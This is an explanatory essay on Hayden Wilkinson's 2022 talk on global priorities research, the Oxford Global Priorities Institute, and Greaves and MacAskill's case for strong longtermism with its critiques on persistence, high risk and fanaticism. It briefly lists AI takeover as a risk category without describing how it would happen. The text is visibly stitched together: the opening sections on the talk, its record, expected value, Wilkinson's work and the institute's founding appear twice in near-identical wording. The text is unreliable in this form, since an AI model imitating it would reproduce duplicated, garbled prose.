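# "Global priorities research: why, how, and what have we learned?": Hayden Wilkinson's talk and Hilary Greaves's own answers

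## The talk, its speaker and the institute behind it

"Global priorities research: Why, how, and what have we learned?" is a talk of about 45 minutes by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, from mid-September 2022. Wilkinson was then a postdoctoral research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. Global priorities research is the study of how to use limited resources to do the most good. It is closely tied to effective altruism (EA), the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. Anyone who takes that project seriously has to choose between very different causes, such as treating malaria now and preventing a pandemic decades from now. The choice depends on questions that can't be settled by field trials, such as how much the interests of future people count and how to act on a very small chance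 of an enormous benefit.

Hilary Greaves, the Oxford philosopher who was GPI's founding director, did not give this talk, but she has answered the same questions in a research agenda for the institute, a paper on strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today), and a 2020 talk on how little people know about the long-run effects of their actions. The 2020 talk drew a long discussion on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism.

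### The record of the talk

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) credits the talk to Wilkinson in *Public talks (GPI researchers)*. So do Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini in *Future Matters Reader*, a podcast that carries audio versions of work on the long-term future. Their episode came out on 13 March 2023 and runs for 44 minutes and 42 seconds. In the episode notes, they date the talk to mid-September 2022 and say it had been unlisted until the episode's release, which presumably means that only people with the link could find the video online.

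According to GPI's two-sentence abstract, Wilkinson would explain what global priorities research is, argue that it is valuable, and present key findings that may have a major impact on whether longtermism is true. GPI pitched the talk at listeners with anywhere from no knowledge of the field to a moderate amount. The same two editors, writing as Pablo and matthew.vandermerwe (2023), gave the talk one sentence in their newsletter, *Future Matters #8*. That sentence shows that Wilkinson argued the research is high-impact, so the talk defended the field as well as surveying it. Neither text names any of the findings. GPI posted transcripts of several other talks but apparently not of this one, so any account of which results Wilkinson chose or how the argument ran would be guesswork.

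No source gives a venue for the talk. One possibility is EAGxOxford 2022, a conference for students and young professionals interested in effective altruism. GPI also lists a Wilkinson talk titled "Key findings from Global Priorities Research", which it says Wilkinson presented there on 13 September. However, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxOxford 2022* says the conference took place on 26 and 27 March 2022, at the Examination Schools in Oxford. The September date is most likely a clerical error. The Global Priorities Institute's *All Videos* shows "13 September 2022" beside the title, which is probably the day the institute posted the video, and someone then seems to have copied it into the description as the date of the event.

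The two talks are probably different. They have separate titles and separate entries on GPI's pages, and one seems to have been public from September 2022 while the other stayed unlisted for six more months. It is unclear how much material they share. The mid-September date for the longer-titled talk is slightly uncertain, because it is so close to the posting date of the other video and may also be a posting date. The CV that Wilkinson put online around 2023 lists neither talk.

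GPI credits at least six talks to Greaves, two of them older than the institute:

- "Repugnant Interventions", EA Global Melbourne, August 2015
- "Extinction Risk and Population Ethics", Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, June 2016
- "Doing good together: Collectivism vs. coordination", EA Global London, November 2017
- "The Case for Longtermism", GPI, June 2019
- "Evidence, cluelessness and the long term", Effective Altruism Student Summit, October 2020
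- "On the desire to make a difference", 10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research, June 2022

### Expected value, longtermism and Wilkinson's own work

Seeing why findings in philosophy could matter to a donor requires two ideas. The first is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 100 people, and another has a 1% chance of saving 50,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The first programme has an expected value of 100 lives, and the second has an expected value of 0.01 × 50,000, or 500 lives. Someone who goes by expected value therefore picks the second, even though it will very probably save nobody.

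The other is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute defined it more strongly at its *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, three months before Wilkinson's talk, as the claim that agents who want to do the most good should focus on the very long-run future *rather than* on more immediate considerations, because the future of sentient life may be so vast. The usual argument for this relies on expected value. If the future might hold a trillion lives, then lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, which is more than almost any charity can hope to save.

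The multiplication is easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in the numbers that go into it. One question is whether anyone can know that an act lowers the risk, by one in a million or by any amount. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher who worked with GPI, gave a 2019 talk on whether we can predictably improve the far future. Another question is whether it is right to multiply at all when the probabilities are so small. This is Wilkinson's specialism. According to Wolfson College, Oxford's page *Hayden Wilkinson*, his main research question is how to evaluate chances of doing an enormous amount of good with very low probability. His article "In defence of fanaticism" appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. Fanaticism, as a technical term, is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can outweigh any certain smaller good, and as the title indicates, Wilkinson defends it.

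His doctoral thesis, finished at the Australian National University in 2021, was on infinite aggregation. The problem is that if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many good and bad lives, the total value of the world may be infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. Adding a million happy lives to an infinite total does not change it. A theory that ranks acts by the total value of their outcomes could then not rank any act above another, so the case for longtermism described two paragraphs above would fail, as would the case for malaria nets. Wilkinson and Tarsney later wrote a chapter together on longtermism in an infinite world.

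Wilkinson was the institute's head of research operations in 2018 and a visiting fellow in the winter of 2019–20, before he took up the postdoctoral post in August 2021. In December 2022 he spoke at a workshop about how funding bodies try to measure and compare the impact of philosophical research projects; the Global Priorities Institute's *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* gives the programme. So by the end of that year he was working on the value of research, the "why" in the title of his September talk, but this is not evidence of what he told his audience about it.

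### Why build an institute for this?

In December 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Michelle Hutchinson about the effort to set up a research institute at Oxford that would work out humanity's most important priorities. According to 80,000 Hours (2017), the hope was that this work would guide money and talent to where they could have the biggest impact. That month Greaves and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, published a research agenda for the institute. Greaves directed the institute from 2017 to 2022, with support from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to IAI's *Hilary Greaves*.

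The case for paying philosophers and economists to think about charity, instead of giving the money to charity directly, rests on the value of information. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend. Cause A does one unit of good per dollar for certain. Cause B does three units per dollar if a disputed philosophical claim is true and none if it is false, and the foundation gives the claim a 25% chance of being true. B's expected value is 0.75 units per dollar, so the foundation picks A and does 100 million units of good. If research could settle the claim first, there would be a 25% chance that the foundation would switch to B and do 300 million units, and a 75% chance that it would stay with A and do 100 million. The average is 150 million, so the research would be worth 50 million units. Research with only a 10% chance of settling the claim would still be worth 5 million units. That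 is as much good as an extra $5 million for cause A would do, and a few years of a philosopher's salary is far less than $5 million.

This explains much of the enthusiasm for global priorities research. In 80,000 Hours' *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important than I thought* (2020), co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote that the field had long been one of the organisation's top priority areas and now looked even more promising. He wanted more investment in it, both in absolute terms and relative to other work. One of his examples was the question of how to compare global health with existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or its whole future), which has much the same structure as the choice between A and B.

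The example also shows how the case for the research can fail. The gain is zero if the foundation would have ignored the answer, and it is halved if the foundation has spent half the money before the answer arrives. The one-in-ten chance is also a guess. Philosophers have argued about some of these questions for a very long time without settling them, so a sceptic could reasonably put the chance at one in a thousand. The research would then be worth $50,000, and the salary would no longer look cheap. A defender can answer that research can be useful without settling a question. Raising the foundation's credence from 25% to 40% would make B worth 1.2 units per dollar, which is enough to change its choice. That seems to me only partly right as a general defence, because research can also move a credence in the wrong direction.

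## The talk, its speaker and the institute behind it

"Global priorities research: Why, how, and what have we learned?" is a talk of about 45 minutes by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, from mid-September 2022. Wilkinson was then a postdoctoral research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. Global priorities research is the study of how to use limited resources to do the most good. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. Anyone who takes that project seriously soon has to choose between very different causes, such as treating malaria now and preventing a pandemic decades from now. The choice depends on things that no field trial can measure, such as how much the interests of future people count or how to act on a very small chance of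 an enormous benefit.

Hayden Wilkinson gave this talk, not Hilary Greaves, the Oxford philosopher who was GPI's founding director. Greaves has answered the same questions in a research agenda for the institute, a paper on strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today), and a 2020 talk on how little anyone knows about the long-run effects of their actions. The 2020 talk drew a long discussion on the EA Forum, an online forum for people interested in effective altruism.

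### The record of the talk

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) credits the talk to Wilkinson in its *Public talks (GPI researchers)*, as do Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini in *Future Matters Reader*, a podcast that carries audio versions of work on the long-term future. Their episode was released on 13 March 2023 and runs for 44 minutes and 42 seconds. In the episode notes, they dated the talk to mid-September 2022 and wrote that it had been unlisted until March 2023, so presumably the video was online but only people with the link could find it.

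According to GPI's two-sentence abstract, Wilkinson would explain what global priorities research is, argue that it is valuable, and present key findings that may have a major impact on whether longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, is true. GPI aimed the talk at listeners with anything from no knowledge of the field to a moderate amount. In *Future Matters #8*, the editors Pablo and matthew.vandermerwe (2023) described the talk in one sentence, reporting that Wilkinson argued that the research is high-impact. Neither text names a single finding. GPI posted transcripts of several other talks but apparently not of this one, so it would be guesswork to say which results Wilkinson chose or how the argument went.

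No source gives a venue for the talk. One possible venue is EAGxOxford 2022, a conference for students and young professionals interested in effective altruism. GPI also lists a Wilkinson talk called "Key findings from Global Priorities Research", which it says he presented there on 13 September. But the organisers' page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxOxford 2022*, dates the conference to 26 and 27 March, at the Examination Schools in Oxford. The mismatch is probably a clerical error. The Global Priorities Institute's *All Videos* shows "13 September 2022" beside the talk's title, probably because the institute posted the video that day, and someone seems to have copied that date into the description as the day of the event.

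The two talks are probably different. They have separate titles and separate entries on GPI's pages, and one seems to have been public from September 2022 while the other stayed unlisted for six more months. It is unclear how much material they share. The mid-September date for the longer-titled talk is slightly uncertain, because it is so close to the date the other video was posted and may also be a posting date. The CV Wilkinson put online around 2023 lists neither talk.

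GPI credits at least six talks to Greaves, and the first two are older than the institute:

- "Repugnant Interventions", EA Global Melbourne, August 2015
- "Extinction Risk and Population Ethics", Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, June 2016
- "Doing good together: Collectivism vs. coordination", EA Global London, November 2017
- "The Case for Longtermism", GPI, June 2019
- "Evidence, cluelessness and the long term", Effective Altruism Student Summit, October 2020
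- "On the desire to make a difference", 10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research, June 2022

### Expected value, longtermism and Wilkinson's own work

Much of the field starts from expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 100 people, and another has a 1% chance of saving 50,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of the first is 100 lives, and the expected value of the second is 0.01 × 50,000, or 500 lives. Someone who goes by expected value therefore picks the second, despite its 99% chance of saving nobody.

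The usual argument for longtermism also relies on expected value. If the future might hold a trillion lives, then an act that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity can hope to save. GPI stated the view rather strongly. Its *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, from June 2022, described longtermism as the claim that people who want to do the most good should focus on the very long-run future *rather than* on more immediate considerations, because the future of sentient life may be so vast.

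The multiplication is easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in the inputs. One question is whether anyone can know that an act lowers the risk at all, let alone by one in a million. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who has written with Wilkinson, gave a 2019 talk on whether we can predictably improve the far future. Another question is whether it is right to multiply at all when the probabilities are so small, which is Wilkinson's specialism. According to his Wolfson College, Oxford profile (*Hayden Wilkinson*), his broad question is how to evaluate opportunities to do enormous good with very low probability. His article "In defence of fanaticism" appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. Fanaticism here is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can outweigh any certain smaller good.

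Wilkinson finished his doctoral thesis, on infinite aggregation, at the Australian National University in 2021. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many good and bad lives, the total value of the world may be infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. Adding a million happy lives to an infinite total leaves the same total. A theory that ranks acts by the total value of their outcomes would then be unable to rank any act above another, and the arguments for longtermism and for malaria nets would both fail.

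Wilkinson was the institute's head of research operations in 2018 and a visiting fellow there in the winter of 2019–20, before he took up the postdoctoral post in August 2021. By the end of 2022 he was working on the value of research itself. The programme in the Global Priorities Institute's *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* shows that he spoke at the December workshop about how funding bodies try to measure and compare the impact of philosophical research. The "why" in the title of the September talk was therefore an active research topic for him, though this doesn't show what he told his audience about it.

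### Why build an institute for this

In December 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Michelle Hutchinson about the effort to set up an institute at Oxford that would work out humanity's most important priorities. According to 80,000 Hours (2017), the hope was that the work would help guide money and talent to where they could have the biggest impact. That month Greaves and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, published a research agenda for the institute. Greaves directed the institute from 2017 to 2022, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supported it, according to IAI's *Hilary Greaves*.

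The best argument for paying philosophers and economists to think about doing good, rather than giving the same money to a charity, is a calculation of the value of information. In an invented example, a foundation has $100 million to spend. Cause A does one unit of good per dollar for certain. Cause B does three units per dollar if a disputed philosophical claim is true and none if it is false, and the foundation gives the claim a 25% chance of being true. B's expected value is 0.75 units per dollar, so the foundation picks A and does 100 million units of good. If research could settle the claim first, the foundation would have a 25% chance of switching to B and doing 300 million units, and a 75% chance of staying with A and doing 100 million. The average is 150 million, so perfect research would be worth 50 million units. Research with only a one in ten chance of settling the claim would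 still be worth 5 million units, as much as an extra $5 million for cause A, which is far more than a philosopher costs.

This reasoning helps explain why supporters rated the field so highly. In 80,000 Hours' *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important than I thought* (2020), co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote that the organisation had rated it a top priority area for some time and that it had come to look even more promising. Todd wanted more investment in it, in absolute terms and relative to other work. One of his examples was how to compare global health with existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or its whole future), a comparison with much the same structure as the choice between A and B.

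The example also shows how the case for the research can fail. The gain is zero if the foundation would have ignored the answer, and it halves if the foundation has spent half the money before the answer arrives. Somebody also has to make up the one-in-ten chance. Philosophers have long argued about some of these questions without settling them, so a sceptic could reasonably put the chance at one in a thousand. The research would then be worth $50,000, and the salary would no longer look cheap. A defender can reply that research need not settle a question to be useful. Raising the foundation's 25% to 40% would be enough to change its choice, since B would then do 1.2 units per dollar. That is a fair reply, but it helps only if the research tends to move people towards the truth.

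Greaves discussed the institute in an October 2018 interview, and Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, described its aim as harnessing the brainpower of academia for the most important research questions. Their opening example was a customer who notices that a barista has given back a dollar too little and must decide whether to push back through the queue. Greaves thinks that even this decision will alter the identities of almost all future people. That is a problem for anyone who wants to rank acts by their total effects, and a recognisable one in academic philosophy.

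*A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves et al., 2020) describes the field's question as one that draws naturally on central themes of economics and philosophy. The people best trained to make progress on it therefore already have university posts, and many of them could do the work without caring about effective altruism. They need a reason to find the problems interesting and a way to publish on them without harming their careers. Universities also provide referees, which matters because a movement whose donors and researchers mostly agree with each other needs critics with no stake in the conclusion, especially when the conclusion is as surprising as longtermism.

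### How the institute worked

In a talk posted by the Global Priorities Institute, Teru Thomas, one of its philosophers, described the institute's mission as "foundational academic research on how to do the most good". The research was foundational in that the institute's staff generally studied the premises behind estimates of particular charities' cost-effectiveness, rather than making such estimates themselves.

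The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an economist marks down future costs and benefits, shows how much a conclusion can depend on a premise. At 3% a year, $1,000 of climate damage two centuries from now counts as less than $3 today. At 1% it counts as about $137. The economist Christian Gollier gave a GPI talk on the economics and ethics of choosing a rate, and on how deep uncertainty about civilisation's future should affect that choice. In philosophy, Katie Steele asked whether morality favours caution, and argued that risk aversion as people ordinarily understand it is not a convincing moral reason for choosing one act over another. Some speakers combined economics and philosophy. At the December 2022 workshop, Julian Jamison presented surveys from Brazil, China and the UK on questions such as how bad death is at different ages and how much weight animals should get against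 humans.

The Global Priorities Institute released most of this as working papers in its own series, which authors then submitted to journals. It also ran research workshops. Wilkinson spoke at the second in 2019, and the institute had reached its thirteenth by December 2023. June was its busy month. Within about three weeks in 2022, it held memorial lectures in honour of the economist Anthony Atkinson and the philosopher Derek Parfit, a four-day student workshop and the tenth research workshop.

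Training was the other half of the plan. According to a progress report from the Global Priorities Institute, the institute hired four postdoctoral researchers who started in autumn 2020, two in economics and two in philosophy, and three more philosophers, including Wilkinson, for the following year. It also offered visits for doctoral students and predoctoral fellowships, which Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, then the institute's assistant director, described in a 20-minute talk at the October 2020 student summit, where Greaves also spoke, on cluelessness. EA Global (2020) published the transcript of O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's talk as *An introduction to global priorities research*.

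### Slow and narrow

Academic work takes a long time to come out, and Wilkinson's CV is typical. He presented "Infinite aggregation and risk" at a conference in Moscow in 2018, and a journal published it in 2023. "In defence of fanaticism" was quicker, going from talks in 2020 to print in 2022. The institute's largest collective project was an edited volume of essays on longtermism. By its progress report of about late 2021, the institute had commitments for 33 chapters, and Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal. The book is dated 2025. Four or five years is a serious delay for a donor who has to allocate money every year, and the invented foundation may have spent much of its $100 million by then.

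The delay is shorter for people who follow the working papers. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's chapter on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes is in the 2025 volume, but van der Merwe and Stafforini released an audio version in March 2023. The extra years are mostly spent on refereeing and printing. That matters less to an EA funder, who will read a draft, than to outside academics and officials, who may wait for the published version. A university institute was best placed to reach those academics and officials.

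The more interesting complaint is about narrowness. Greaves and her co-authors called the field "a broad umbrella" in principle, then listed the themes under it that interested GPI at the time. In practice, much of the work was on longtermism. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan acknowledged the narrow focus in his 2020 talk, and the workshop organisers used two headings, longtermism and "general issues in cause prioritisation". Someone who wants to know whether an extra dollar does more for farm animals or for people with malaria could get help from work on animal and human welfare, but a good part of the institute's output was about other topics.

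There is a decent defence of GPI's focus on longtermism. If longtermism is true, it changes nearly every priority, and if it is false, people who act on it are wasting a great deal of money, so, as in the foundation example, it is a sensible premise to check first. This defence works only if GPI really was checking, and the evidence that it was is mixed but mostly favourable. The workshop organisers invited arguments against longtermism as well as for it, and outsiders had agreed to write 29 of the 33 chapters in the planned volume. In their chapter, Shulman and Thornley argued that longtermists should press governments for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, without appealing to the overwhelming importance of the future. But an institute that takes money from a funder close to effective altruism and makes longtermism its leading theme will tend to attract people who already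 find the view plausible. Referees correct for some of this, since they can reject bad arguments for longtermism, but they have no say over which questions the institute's researchers take up.

GPI closed in July 2025, a month after the last events on its calendar. Greaves is one of the three editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, also dated 2025, which includes a chapter by Tarsney and Wilkinson on what happens to longtermism if the world is infinite.

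## The case for strong longtermism and the challenges to it

Greaves's fullest answer to the question of what matters most is "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a paper with MacAskill. It had circulated for six years before it appeared in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, as the first chapter after the introduction. The 2019 version considered a single philanthropist with $10,000 to give away. In June 2021, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) shifted the focus to a whole society deciding how to spend its money, and kept the philanthropist as a secondary case. They also revised their definitions, as the Global Priorities Institute (2021) told EA Forum readers. The 2025 chapter probably keeps the 2021 population estimates, since Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cited it before publication for a range of 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ future people, which fits the 2021 figures.

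The paper defends two claims. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that people ought to choose such options. Someone who thinks that nobody has a duty to do the most good, for example, could accept the first claim and reject the second. "The far future" means everything after some distant date, such as 100 years from now, and "best" means best on the information available at the time.

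### The argument and its numbers

The argument starts from the number of lives the future could hold. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10,000 more centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 10¹⁴ lives. If it settles the Milky Way and most minds are digital, the number could be 10⁴⁵. Any average across these scenarios depends mostly on the largest ones. Even a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, 10¹⁸ as a low one, and 10¹⁴ as a "restricted" one for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

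A vast future supports strong longtermism only if people can predictably affect it. Most effects fade or become unpredictable, and Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions. The exceptions they give involve "persistent states", which the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. If people today can change the chance of the world entering a good persistent state instead of a bad one, the effect needn't fade.

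Greaves and MacAskill then compare this with the best that money can do in the near future. They use insecticide-treated malaria nets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They leave out any long-run effects of the nets.

Asteroid detection is the alternative to the nets that is easiest to quantify. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had found most of the large asteroids near Earth by 2012, at a cost of $71 million, so the remaining risk is small. The paper puts the chance of an asteroid at least 10 km wide hitting Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million. It assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people reduce that 1% by a twentieth. Multiplying the three numbers gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 3.3 × 10⁻¹². Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 spent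 reduces the risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. If there are 10²⁴ future lives at stake, $100 saves about 280,000 lives in expectation, which the paper rounds to 300,000. With 10¹⁸ it saves 0.28 lives, still eleven times as many as the nets save. With 10¹⁴ the nets save far more. The break-even point is around 9 × 10¹⁶ future lives.

Greaves and MacAskill give similar estimates for pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI):

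| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI row covers two dangers, that AI systems take over and that a dictator uses them to entrench a regime indefinitely. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. They admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for these figures. In the last column, AI safety is the only row that beats the nets, so a reader who rules out space settlement and digital minds has to rest the whole case on the least well-supported figures in the paper. Greaves and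 MacAskill reply that the numbers would have to be absurdly low to reverse the result. Even with 10¹⁴ future lives, nets come out ahead if the chance of catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion averts only 0.001% of that risk, but they consider this combination unreasonable.

The paper's argument from these comparisons to axiological strong longtermism also requires the premise that decisions about how to spend money and which career to choose are the most important ones people face. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a later chapter by Greaves and Tarsney, examines the gap between what the standard arguments establish and a more expansive longtermism, and reaches no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

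The calculations also assume that value is the total of everyone's welfare, and that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. The authors concede that equal weighting is close to essential, since even a modest discount on welfare just because it is in the future would defeat the argument. The argument depends less on the first assumption. On some views in population ethics, extinction is no loss to the people who then never exist, so preventing it does much less good. But a future under a permanent AI dictatorship would contain a great many people, and improving their lives is good on most views.

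### From "best" to "ought"

Greaves and MacAskill argue for the deontic claim without assuming that people must always do whatever has the best consequences. They claim that a person ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral prohibition rules it out. Choosing between two charities usually meets all three conditions, so a donor with a fixed sum ought to give it where it does the most for the far future. The argument doesn't justify atrocities for the sake of the long term, partly because prohibitions on killing are much harder to override.

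A critic can object that no particular person has much of a claim on the donor, because the donation improves each future person's prospects by a minuscule amount, and on some moral theories minuscule benefits never add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would excuse a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, where one more soldier made hardly any difference to any other particular person. This reply is strong, but as they acknowledge in a footnote, the soldier wasn't passing up the chance to save many identified people. A duty to help a huge crowd a little is easier to accept when nobody nearby will die as a result.

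Greaves and MacAskill think the weakest points in the axiological case are the cost-effectiveness numbers, the reliance on tiny probabilities, and cluelessness about long-run effects, the subject of Greaves's 2020 talk. Other philosophers at GPI worked on the first two.

### When later events erase the effect

In the asteroid calculation, the benefit of saving humanity this century is its whole expected future. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long that benefit can be expected to last. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life in full health), with spending it on pandemic risk research, which slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He deliberately assumes that the research has little effect. If all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise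 the chance of survival by one percentage point, $1 million would raise it by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Suppose the research does save humanity. A war in the year 5000 might still kill everyone, and the earlier rescue would make no difference from then on. The rescue could also stop making a difference because, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved on Earth and built its own civilisation. Tarsney gives events of both kinds a single constant yearly rate, *r*. The probability that the rescue's effect still exists after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and adding this up over all future years gives an average duration of 1/*r*. At 1% a year, the effect lasts 100 years on average and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. At 0.01% a year, it lasts 10,000 years on average and has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand.

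Whether 10,000 years is long enough depends on how much is at stake each year. In one of Tarsney's models, humanity spreads through space at a constant speed, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. A note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* puts the crucial rate in this model, below which the research beats public health, at about 0.000135 a year, or 1 in 7,400.

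In the other model, humanity stays on Earth, and matching public health is much harder. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, survival is worth 10 billion QALYs a year, so the $1 million buys 0.0002 expected QALYs for each year the effect lasts. The effect would have to last 50 million years to match public health. But this result depends heavily on Tarsney's pessimism about how much money can reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies a reduction 500,000 times as large for the same money, and on that estimate the effect would need to last only 100 years.

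The main reply to the challenge is that nobody knows the rate. Someone might be 99% sure that it is 1% a year but think there is a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year. The expected duration is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,100 years, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely lower rate. Tarsney finds that this kind of uncertainty makes the expected-value case for longtermism look robust. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case then depends on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits.

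### Why high risk can make safety work less valuable

Many people who want more spending on reducing existential risk also think the risk is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk often makes safety work less valuable rather than more.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Suppose the risk is 20% and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. The action has a 2% chance of saving the world. But a saved world still faces a 20% risk in each later century, so it would last only five centuries on average, counting this one. The action is therefore worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is instead 2%, cutting it by a tenth has only a 0.2% chance of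 saving the world, but a saved world would last 50 centuries on average, and 0.002 × 50 is also a tenth of a century. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth doesn't depend on the level of risk, and even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century.

If the action cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed share, it is less valuable when risk is high. A one-point cut is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. High risk also makes a fixed-share cut less valuable if economic or population growth makes later centuries more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the present century at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5 times at 20%.

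This objection applies to Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. Their figure of 10¹⁴ future lives requires humanity to last 10,000 centuries, which corresponds to an average risk of about 0.01% a century. At a constant 20%, with 10 billion lives a century, the expected number of later lives is only about 40 billion. On their own figures, $100 of AI safety spending would then save about 0.04 lives in expectation. That is still slightly more than the nets save, but far below the large multiple that strong longtermism needs.

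The pessimist's best reply is that the danger is temporary. On this view, which goes back to Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control it, and will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the case. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasts 20 centuries, the figure falls to three, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety whatever anyone does now.

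Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting such a drop in risk unconvincing. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would make it hundreds of times safer. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand. A colony on Mars might not help much against a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, more seriously, but he doubts that it applies to dangers from new technology. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a serious omission, since AI is many pessimists' main worry and the strongest example in Greaves and MacAskill's paper.

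The case for longtermism requires a reasonable chance that later centuries will be much safer, but not confidence that they will be. A 10% credence in the two-century scenario contributes 16 centuries of expected value, compared with a tenth of a century in the constant-risk model. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson cites a 2023 reply by Richard Yetter Chappell to Thorstad's doubts about the size of the expected future, and calls it persuasive. Thorstad's calculation is still a good argument against assuming that a high risk of extinction automatically strengthens the case for longtermism.

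### Tiny probabilities

Many people distrust this whole way of reasoning because of its fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but taking it almost certainly means that the thousand die and no one is saved. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

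In "In defence of fanaticism", Wilkinson argues that rejecting such gambles leads to worse problems. The main argument starts with saving 1,000 lives for certain. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 looks better. The trade is then repeated, each time cutting the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplying the number of people saved by ten, or by a larger number if ten isn't enough. After about 2,750 trades, the probability is below one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

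Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to say that at some point no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny drop in probability. A rule of ignoring any chance below one in a million has this implication, because it gives full weight to a chance just above that threshold and none to a chance just below it.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes choices depend on events nobody can affect. Suppose each additional good life adds less value the more good the world already contains. The ranking of two charities might then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so a donor would have reason to learn about ancient Egypt before giving.

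These are real drawbacks, but the step-by-step argument also works in reverse. Someone who is more certain that the final gamble is wrong than that every trade is right can conclude that at least one trade is bad, without knowing which. People reason similarly about a heap of sand. They accept that removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap, although no single grain seems to make the difference. Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, and conclude only tentatively that it doesn't.

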